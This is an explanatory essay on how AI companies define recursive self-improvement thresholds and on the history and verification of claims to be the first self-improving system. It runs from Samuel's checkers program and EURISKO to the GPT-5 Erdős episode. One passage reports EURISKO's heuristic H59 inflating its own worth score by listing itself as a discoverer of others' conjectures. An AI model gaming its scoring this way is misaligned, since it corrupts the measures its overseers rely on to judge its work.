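OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to draw such lines. Each company publishes a framework that links safety precautions to what its models can do and includes a threshold for AI that takes over AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks "AI Self-improvement" at two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if it brings about a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI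 requires safeguards even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still used the existing version the following month to classify the cybersecurity skills of its Astra model. OpenAI's language is looser in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, which lists among the company's goals finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". A loop that includes people is not fully automated research, so "self-improvement" there must mean something broader than the Critical level.

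Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) calls its threshold "Automated R&D". A model can cross it in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to reach, or look set to reach, double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

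Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If models normally become 9 times as capable in a year, on some measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would become 81 times (9 × 9) as capable at the doubled rate. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice as much research work does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. Some readers thought an earlier version meant productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the point in April.

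The two companies' lines fall in different places:

| Hypothetical situation | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| AI could replace all research staff at human level, for three times the cost | Crossed | Unclear: fully automated, but not superhuman |
| AI triples the rate of progress, and the trend is still accelerating | Crossed | Not crossed on speed alone |
| AI doubles the rate of progress, but a chip shortage halves it again | Not crossed on speed alone | Not crossed on speed alone |
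| An agent rewrites its editing tool and fixes ten more bugs in 100 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The same event could therefore trigger one company's precautions and not the other's. Both thresholds measure the effect on a company's research, as Clark's prosaic version does, though they require a much larger effect. Neither depends on whether a system has changed itself, so a start-up could truthfully announce a self-improving agent that falls far short of both, while a laboratory could cross both with models that build their successors but never edit themselves.

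Anthropic revised its threshold again in July to settle cases where a chip shortage, or anything else, cancels out the acceleration from AI. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that crossing the threshold should mean that rapid recursive self-improvement has begun, and concedes that this has been hard to turn into a measurable test. In February, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

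*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist", even though current models already surpass people at some narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT‑5.5, and calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed the line. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers comment publicly on its risk reports, but Anthropic decides whether its models have reached the threshold.

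## Earlier systems that could be called first, 1959 to 2003

By the broadest definitions, computer programs were improving themselves in the 1950s. Stricter definitions move the date to the 1980s or 1990s, and a few exclude everything built before 2003. The original papers help settle many of these cases because they often state openly what the program changed and what the researchers did by hand.

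### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel chose checkers for his work on machine learning because its rules are simple. In 1955 he finished the first version of his program that could learn, and he showed it on television in February 1956. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways the program learned.

The program chose a move by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. In the more ambitious version, the score was a weighted sum,

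score = piece advantage + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆,

where each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each c is a coefficient that sets how much the feature counts. Samuel did not let the program alter the piece advantage, because it defined the task. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces more and more skilfully.

The simpler method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, it had in effect searched six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played openings well and was better than an average novice overall.

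The other way was to change the coefficients. After each move, the program looked ahead to score the current position and compared the result with the score it had saved for its previous position. If the earlier score was too low, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. The 16 features came from a list of 38, and the program moved any feature that repeatedly proved the least useful to the back of the list. The program practised by playing against itself. One side, Alpha, kept adjusting its coefficients, while the other, Beta, used the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's coefficients. If Alpha lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to get it out of a dead end.

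In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Samuel then identified the problems and revised the learning procedure. Among other changes, he allowed new features only every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, but learning had clearly become more stable.

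Samuel's checkers program improved its own play, but Samuel himself made the improvements to how it learned. He also wrote all 38 features because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He concluded that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that a much stronger version still could not outplay masters.

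### Whether a fixed learning rule disqualifies a system

Ren and colleagues exclude Samuel's program because its learning algorithm never changed. That fits their introduction, which describes self-improvement as a system's ability to modify "its own underlying optimization mechanisms and operational logic".

Their looser formal definition for modern agents accepts weight updates made by a fixed outside procedure. Samuel's program has a counterpart for every part of the definition except the language model. Its coefficients correspond to the weights, θ, its games supply the learning signal, and its correction rule is the update procedure, U.

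If a fixed learning rule disqualifies Samuel's program, it should also disqualify STaR and much of the other work on training models that the survey counts as self-improvement. The survey's two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because its formal definition covers only agents built on large models and its history section says only that Samuel's program was not "fully self-referential". But the kind of model inside a system has no bearing on whether a fixed learning rule should disqualify it.

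A good reason to keep the strict standard is that, without it, almost any program that learns from its own games or mistakes counts as self-improving, and the term means little more than "learning". But under the strict standard, many systems that researchers now call self-improving would not qualify. Whichever standard a company chooses, it has to apply the same one to its own system and to Samuel's.

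### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could change some of the rules by which it made changes. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which searched for mathematical concepts using rules of thumb, or heuristics, that Lenat had written. AM eventually stopped finding new concepts because it could not find new heuristics for the areas it discovered. *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983) explains how Lenat designed EURISKO to address this problem.

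EURISKO stored every concept as a record with labelled fields. A heuristic was a record too, with fields for its conditions, its actions and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because heuristics worked on records, they could also work on one another. In one case that Lenat describes, this happened:

1. A heuristic proposed generalising any operation that had often succeeded. It picked out another heuristic, H12.
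2. EURISKO made a copy of H12 in which one condition said OR instead of AND.
3. The copy appeared relevant more often but was not actually relevant any more often, so EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

Unlike Samuel's checkers program, EURISKO changed how it would make later changes, which recursive self-improvement requires. But a single rule of this kind may not have made it much better at improving itself.

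Lenat stored EURISKO's control code in a form that the program could rewrite, but its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs". He also found that a heuristic called H59 had quickly reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. He had to put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not modify it. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, but it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

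In mathematics, the program ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 new concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting. Eleven were useful heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

### How much the tournament victories prove

EURISKO is best known for winning a war game. In the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 records about the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of about 20 large ships. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into new design rules.

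The result was an odd fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour.

Lenat did much of the work. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" in his own favour and thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable. He recognised the value of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

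The game may also have been easy to win. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that any method that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. Lenat's own description gives this some support, since the battles were tactically trivial and EURISKO's discoveries were mostly loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

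The victories are good evidence that the fleets were strong, since the opponents were real players trying to win, but they are weaker evidence that EURISKO improved itself. Lenat did not report a run without his pruning, which would be needed to separate EURISKO's contribution from his own. He also did not report a run in which EURISKO designed fleets using only its original heuristics, which would be needed to show that the new ones mattered.

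Lenat did report two results that give some support to calling EURISKO self-improving. Many of the 1981 design rules were useless in 1982, but a more general heuristic, to prefer nearly extreme designs to fully extreme ones, quickly led to a ship that played a key part in the second win. In a simulation of biological evolution, random mutations produced almost no progress, while mutations guided by heuristics produced rapid progress, though Lenat gave no figures for the comparison. EURISKO had found such heuristics easily.

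Lenat's pruning does not disqualify EURISKO under a definition that only requires the system to propose changes, but it matters a great deal under one that also requires the system to select them. Ren and colleagues, citing Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, argue that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user as a judge. Schmidhuber has a rival candidate for "first", but the criticism is hard to dismiss because Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit.

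### Learning to learn: the 1987 thesis and the 1993 network

Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), tried to use learning to improve the learning method itself. In genetic programming, a computer varies a population of programs and keeps the ones that do best. People normally write the procedure that produces the variations. The thesis applied genetic programming to that procedure too, then to the procedure for changing it, and so on.

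Schmidhuber's later claim to the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" rests on his 1987 thesis. But EURISKO was already running in 1981, and by the time Lenat described it in 1983, it had changed some of its own rules for making changes. The thesis's catalogue entry lists EURISKO among the keywords, so Schmidhuber knew of it. His claim therefore needs a definition that excludes EURISKO, most plausibly by requiring the system to evaluate its changes without a person's judgement. That requirement is reasonable, but "concrete design" does not express it. Schmidhuber's 2017 slides give experimental results for some of his later systems but none for the thesis.

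In 1993 Schmidhuber applied the idea to neural networks. Ordinarily, a training program outside the network changes the network's weights by a rule that people have written. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a network with extra inputs and outputs that let it read and change its own weights while it ran, including the weights that controlled the reading and changing. A conventional training method, which Schmidhuber derived by hand, would start the process.

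The paper concluded that a network could "in principle" run and improve its own method of changing weights, but it did not show a network doing so to any great benefit. Nearly thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that researchers had proposed such networks since the 1990s but had hardly studied them in practice. There was progress on a related problem in 2001, when, according to Schmidhuber's slides, Sepp Hochreiter trained a network that learned its own learning algorithm for quadratic functions that was faster than the standard training method.

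### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber set out a more practical approach in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994). *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) reports the fullest early tests.

In their main self-modifying system, the program chooses its next instruction using a table that gives the probability of each possible instruction at each place in the program. The system has no separate learning program. Most instructions do ordinary work, such as adding two numbers, but one raises a chosen probability in the table by 15 percent. When the program happens to run that instruction, it changes what it is likely to do later, including how often it will change itself again.

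Most random changes of this kind do harm, so the system needs a way to get rid of them. The success-story algorithm saves the old probabilities before each change and records the time and the total reward so far. Every so often it checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest recorded time than since the one before it. If not, it restores the old probabilities and checks the previous change in the same way. After a check, the changes that survive always satisfy

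R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …,

where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the times at which the surviving changes began.

Suppose the system makes change A at step 100 and change B at step 200:

| Step | Total reward | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Nothing to check yet | The system makes change A |
| 200 | 30 | Since A: 20/100 = 0.20 per step. Since the start: 30/200 = 0.15 | A stays, and the system makes change B |
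| 300 | 45 | Since B: 15/100 = 0.15. Since A: 35/200 = 0.175 | The system undoes B |
| 300 | 45 | Since A: 35/200 = 0.175. Since the start: 45/300 = 0.15 | A stays |

The system earned more per step after B than it had before A, 0.15 compared with 0.10. It still undid B, because it had earned even more per step between A and B. If it had earned nothing after step 200, it would have undone A as well, since the average since A would have dropped to 20/200 = 0.10, no better than the 30/300 = 0.10 since the start. Whether an early change survives therefore depends on everything that comes after it, including later changes that it made possible. Time spent on learning counts too, so a change that takes too long to increase earnings may be undone.

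In one experiment, the system had to learn a series of increasingly difficult formulas, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ attempts to find the last formula, while the system needed about 10⁸. The system changed itself roughly 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes remained at the end. In another experiment, two simulated agents had to find keys and open doors for each other. The average length of a trial fell from 300,000 steps to about 5,000.

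A maze experiment tested the undo rule separately. A learning method written by people adjusted the probabilities, with and without the rule. With the rule, the system completed a series of tasks in 873,000 steps instead of 1.82 million, and finished with 63 changes still in effect instead of 996.

No one pruned the system's changes by hand, so its self-improvement depended less on people than EURISKO's had. People still chose the instructions, the rewards and the order of the tasks, and they wrote the undo rule, which the system could not change. The tasks were also tiny compared with designing a fleet.

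It is less clear whether the system became better at improving itself. It ran the self-changing instruction much more often soon after it started, and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. It seems to have learned when to change itself, but Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that it was "quite difficult" to find out how far the system had used self-changes to learn how to make self-changes. A swap test, with early and late versions starting from the same point, would have been one way to find out.

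### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm tries a change and undoes it if the results are poor. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, makes a change only after proving that it will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a program that does its ordinary work and also searches for proofs. Its designers give it a set of axioms, which are formal assumptions about its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, and a utility function, u, which defines what counts as success. It may replace its present program p with a new program p′ only if it can prove from the axioms that

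E(u | switch to p′ now) > E(u | keep p for now),

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is what makes the condition so demanding. A machine that keeps p can go on searching and may find an even better program tomorrow, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

Requiring a proof prevents a rewrite from looking good merely by luck. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, within Gödel's limits on what can be proved. If no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, he argues, people could not do much about it either. In practice that goes too far, because engineers routinely adopt useful changes based on tests.

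To find out whether a new file search improves a coding assistant, a developer would test it on, say, 100 bugs. An assistant built as a Gödel machine would instead have to prove a theorem about the bugs it will encounter, which would require axioms about the mistakes programmers are likely to make. Nobody has written such axioms, and a proof based on false ones would be worthless. Schlak reports that useful proofs are extremely hard to construct in practice.

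A mathematically optimal method can also be far too slow to use. Schmidhuber's slides suggest starting the machine with an algorithm that is the fastest possible "asymptotically", meaning for large enough problems. By that standard, a method that takes n³ + 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is as good as one that takes n³, because the extra term is constant, even though no computer could ever finish 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* was feasible at the time and did run. It reused earlier solutions to change its own search, which made the search about 1,000 times faster on a puzzle with discs and pegs.

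A claim to be the first design requires a dated document and an argument that the design would work as described, while a claim to be the first running system requires evidence that the system did work, on real hardware and in a reasonable time. The Gödel machine has a strong claim to be the first design for a fully self-rewriting program that proves its changes useful, but hardly any claim to be the first system to have improved itself. Every running system also embodies a design, so if EURISKO meets a definition of recursive self-improvement, it predates the 1987 thesis both as a design and as a running system.

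### Who supports Schmidhuber's priority

The case that Schmidhuber was first relies heavily on sources he wrote or co-wrote. He wrote the slides and co-wrote the survey by Ren and colleagues, which dates early work on concrete self-improvement algorithms to his 1987 thesis and gives his work a large place in its history. The 2022 paper by Irie and colleagues, which he also co-wrote, is more cautious and describes the networks proposed since the 1990s as only "potentially capable" of recursive self-improvement.

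Other writers acknowledge Schmidhuber's work without settling whether he was first. Schlak calls him an AI pioneer and notes that he has studied self-improving AI for more than three decades, but does not say that he was first. Zhang and colleagues named the Darwin Gödel Machine after his 2003 design. In the LessWrong wiki, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg count EURISKO among the first recursively self-improving systems. That is hard to reconcile with a first design in 1987 unless "design" has a special meaning.

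A history can be accurate even if its writer co-authored some of the work it covers, and the thesis, the network and the success-story algorithm all took self-reference further than Samuel had. Schmidhuber's strongest claim is probably for the success-story algorithm of 1994 to 1997, rather than for his 1987 work. It is the earliest candidate that clearly ran, changed the way it changed itself, and decided which changes to keep without a person.

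### The earliest system under each definition

The table gives the earliest candidate among these systems for each definition. An older program could displace any of them.

| Definition | Earliest candidate | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and Qu: the system helps to improve its own outputs | Samuel's program (running in 1955, published in 1959) | Uncertain: the definition is so broad that an older machine may well meet it |
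| Ren and colleagues' formal definition, extended beyond large models | Samuel's program | Likely, if its coefficients count as weights |
| Lasting change proposed within the system, with a gain on held-out tasks | Samuel's program | Uncertain: it got better against people, but Samuel did not report scores on one fixed test before and after |
| Li and colleagues' four criteria for recursive self-design | EURISKO (running by 1981, published in 1983) | Likely: battle results helped to decide which heuristics survived |
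| Omohundro: the system understands its own behaviour and changes itself to improve | EURISKO | Uncertain: it kept records of how its heuristics performed, which may not amount to understanding |
| The system changes its own learning procedure, with or without human selection | EURISKO | Likely, though Lenat chose many of the surviving changes |
| Concrete design for recursive self-improvement without a human judge | Schmidhuber's thesis (1987) | Uncertain: the claim rests mainly on his own account |
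| A neural network changes its own weights by a method it can also change | Schmidhuber's network (1993) | Likely as a design, uncertain as a useful working system |
| A running system changes how it changes itself and selects the changes without a person | Success-story system (1994–1997) | Likely, on small tasks |
| Recursive self-improvement confirmed by a swap test | None from 1959 to 2003 | Uncertain: the success-story system might have passed, but its developers reported no such test |
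| The system can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful | Gödel machine (2003) | Likely as a design; no practical system |
| Clark, prosaic: AI brings a laboratory compounding gains in productivity | None from 1959 to 2003 | Likely |
| Clark, maximalist: an AI designs its own successor autonomously | None from 1959 to 2003 | Near certain |

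## Why a claim to be first is hard to check in AI research

Samuel's program, EURISKO, and the success-story system are the earliest known candidates, but someone may find an older one. The same could happen to a company that claims to be first today, and there are now far more papers to search. Companies also seldom state what an earlier system would need to have done to disprove their claim, so anyone checking it has to work that out first.

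### A checking procedure

Suppose a company launches a coding assistant as "the first AI that rewrites its own code without human help". Someone could check this invented claim in five steps:

1. Split the claim into elements. Here the agent edits its own program, no person chooses which edits stay, and an edited version makes later edits. The word "first" also implies that the edits help, so a gain on held-out tasks is a fourth element.
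2. Choose which kind of date counts, and use it for the new system and its predecessors alike.
3. Search under every name that earlier researchers might have used, including names from before language models.
4. Compare each earlier system with the claim, element by element.
5. State the narrowest claim that survives.

Which system counts as first can depend on which date is used. Samuel's program could date from 1955, when it was running, or from 1959, when he described it in print. The date of the idea matters for a claim to the first design, and the date of the first successful run matters for a claim to the first working system. For a claim to have published first, the preprint date is usually best. Peer review makes a result more credible, but it can take a year or more, so the date of a peer-reviewed publication is a poor guide to who came first. The code's release date matters if "first"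 means the first system that other people could run.

A preprint can have several dates, because revised versions appear under the same online entry. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics paper whose first version proved a result for step sizes up to 1/L. The second version extended it to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Credit for the better result should date from the second version.

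For the invented company, the fourth step might produce this table:

| Element | EURISKO (1981) | STOP (2023) | SICA (April 2025) | Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its own program | Its rules, but not its control code | Yes, the improver | Yes | Yes |
| No person chooses the edits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited version makes later edits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
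| Gain on held-out tasks | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Yes, on a second benchmark |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has all four elements, so the claim is false. STOP also has them if its improver counts as "the AI". The company might still be able to say it sells the first coding assistant of this kind, if a search of rival products finds no earlier one.

### The comparison with patent law

Patent examiners do similar work when they check whether an invention is new. Under US law, an earlier publication or product defeats the novelty of a claim only if it alone contains every element, arranged as in the claim. It must also have been public before the relevant filing date and have enabled a skilled person to make the invention. Examiners may combine several sources only under a separate test of whether the combination would have been obvious.

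The single-source rule is useful because it prevents a critic from refuting the invented claim by citing EURISKO for one element and STaR for another, when neither did everything claimed. The rule is also fair to obscure work. In the 1986 case *In re Hall*, a US appeals court accepted a single doctoral thesis, catalogued in a German university library, as prior art. By that standard, Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis would count from the day the public could find it in a catalogue, whether or not anyone read it.

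The analogy with patents also fails in other ways. A patent has fixed wording, a filing date and an examiner who can refuse it, while a company can reword a blog post at any time. Patent law also depends mainly on what the public could have known, so a rival's secret system usually does not defeat a patent, though there are exceptions, such as an earlier application that the patent office has not yet published. But if a laboratory secretly built a self-improving system in 2024, a start-up that built one in 2026 was not the first to do so.

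### Too many papers and too many names

Chen and colleagues found that 74 percent of the 1,250 papers in their July 2026 survey, or about 925, dated from that year. In the subset they used to measure growth, output rose from fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, or more than five a day. The collection is a sample, and its search methods favoured recent work, so the true share from 2026 may be lower. Still, a team that spent three months writing a paper that spring could easily have missed a rival paper that appeared after they started.

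Inconsistent vocabulary makes searching harder. Papers describe systems that self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-distill, self-train or self-evolve, and Chen and colleagues complain that these words obscure very different ambitions. A search for "self-improving agent" could also miss older work by Lenat, who wrote about heuristics, and Schmidhuber, who wrote about learning to learn. Broader searches return more irrelevant results. About one in seven of the papers that the survey added in a second round of searching turned out to be peripheral.

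A survey that starts in 2024 is also of little help in finding predecessors from 1983. Chen and colleagues cite some older landmark papers, but those are easy to find. An obscure paper can refute a claim to be first as well as a famous one can, as OpenAI's staff found in October 2025.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, scattered across more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that labels each one open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom changed 111 labels from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those problems had been solved years before he changed their labels.

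The trouble in October began when Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked, fairly accurately, that GPT-5 had "solved" an Erdős problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, went on to write that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

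Weil's "previously unsolved" implied that no one had ever solved the problems, whereas Sellke had said only that they were "listed as open" on a website. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot, and explained that "open" on the site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Bubeck later wrote, in a message quoted by Marcus, that the original "solved" had been "tongue-in-cheek".

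Some critics undersold the work. Bloom had spent years on the list without finding the papers that the model found, yet Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote up the research in November, they put the ten problems in a chapter on "deep literature search" and a further Erdős result in another on new results.

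Others later made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 and called it, "to the best of our knowledge", the first case of a language model resolving an Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching", Barreto wrote. Problem 397, for which AI also produced a proof, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

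Professionals had similar difficulties. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind screened 700 of the problems that Bloom listed as open. The team found it harder to learn whether a problem had already been solved than to check whether a solution was correct. It settled 13 problems, but later accounts differ on how many of the solutions were new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports five new solutions and eight from the literature, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports four and nine.

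### What a computer can check

Barreto was more successful in January 2026 with Problem 728, which concerns when certain products of whole numbers divide one another. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the start-up Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This meant no one had to trust Barreto or the models that the proof was correct.

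*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people still had to check the claim to be first. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and forum members decided that Barreto's first proof answered only one reading of it. A second proof, two days later, answered the reading they had agreed on. They then had to establish that no human had supplied a mathematical idea, although some of them had wrongly believed that someone had. The forum member KoishiChan, who had found earlier solutions to several problems that AI was claimed to have solved, searched the literature and found none for this one, but Sothanaphan noted that it was "impossible to disprove the possibility" that one existed.

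The result was also less new than its date suggests. Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015, said that a small modification of the old argument should give a similar theorem, and he soon wrote up a proof. One of the lemmas needed was identical to one in the AI's proof. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* asks how to tell whether an AI proof is truly new or a clever reformulation of existing work. In this case, the AI seems to have proved a new theorem using mostly existing methods.

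Lean can check a proof because the proof is finite and contains everything needed to judge it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A claim to be first depends on everything built earlier, and because nobody has a complete list of that, there is no file for a computer to check. A search can only make a predecessor less likely. Suppose that half of all claims of some kind have one published predecessor, and that a good search finds it 80 percent of the time. After an empty search, the chance that a predecessor exists is

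(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6.

A second, equally good and independent search would reduce it to 1 in 26. But searches are rarely independent, because people tend to type the same words into the same databases. KoishiChan's record of finding what others had missed was therefore more useful than several more searches by people who had already looked.

It is also hard to show that the new system is self-improving. Researchers have not agreed on what the term means, whereas mathematicians soon agreed on what Problem 728 meant, and researchers cannot use Lean to verify that a system improved.

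### Secret systems and missing code

A search covers only published work. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see the leading companies' work only through what those companies release, so the most advanced work is mostly hidden. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, presents an October report as a rare look at how the companies are trying to build self-improving AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to publish more detail about how AI speeds up the company's work. That should help, though Anthropic will still choose what to release and when.

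When researchers keep their work secret, a result can become known long after it was achieved. Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s, but Gottfried Leibniz, who developed it independently in the 1670s, published first, in 1684. Either can be called first, depending on whether the date of discovery or the date of publication counts. Similarly, if an AI laboratory announced in 2027 that it had built a self-improving system in 2025, its claim to be first would rest on the earlier date, and outsiders would have only the laboratory's own records to check it against.

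In 1676 Robert Hooke staked his claim to the law of springs without disclosing it by publishing it as a scrambled string of letters, and he revealed the solution two years later. A laboratory could do the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its code and test logs. When it later released the files, anyone could confirm that they matched the fingerprint and so existed when the hash was published. The hash would not show that the system worked, but others could test that by running the released code.

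Without the code, readers often cannot fill in the comparison table. A paper may report that an agent "selects its own improvements" even though a configuration file limits it to three options that an engineer wrote. Mathematicians have a stricter tradition, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that checking an argument should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. Few announcements of self-improving AI would meet that standard, especially when the system runs on a company's unreleased model.

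### Simultaneous discovery and the reward for being first

Several teams often reach the same point at about the same time. SICA appeared in April 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine in May and SEAL in June. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was normal. His *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes a study of 264 discoveries that two or more scientists made independently, 179 of them by exactly two. Merton argued that many other discoveries only appear to be the work of one scientist, because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them often drop their work without publishing it.

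In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton explained why scientists fight so hard over who was first. Science rewards originality mainly with recognition, which goes to the first discoverer. Someone who independently finds the same thing a month later may get almost none, so even modest people have a reason to defend their priority. AI companies also have financial reasons to claim priority. An article in The Attack Surface, based on interviews with AI researchers, notes that the companies answer to investors rather than academic reviewers and have every incentive to exaggerate.

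Credit for a discovery doesn't reliably go to the person who made it first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed what is now called Stigler's law, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He meant it partly as a joke, and credited the law to Merton so that it would be an example of itself. Discoveries tend to be named after whoever made them widely known, so a system's fame as "the first" is poor evidence that it was.

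### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, a simultaneous discovery led to a public quarrel. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow under these equations can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without friction.

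Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found an unusual way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only if the fluid was pushed by an outside force that wasn't smooth. The Millennium Prize rules require any such force to be smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to close that gap with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's.

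| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup for Euler with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Have a proof verified in Lean | |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets AI agents to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | | Agents find blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
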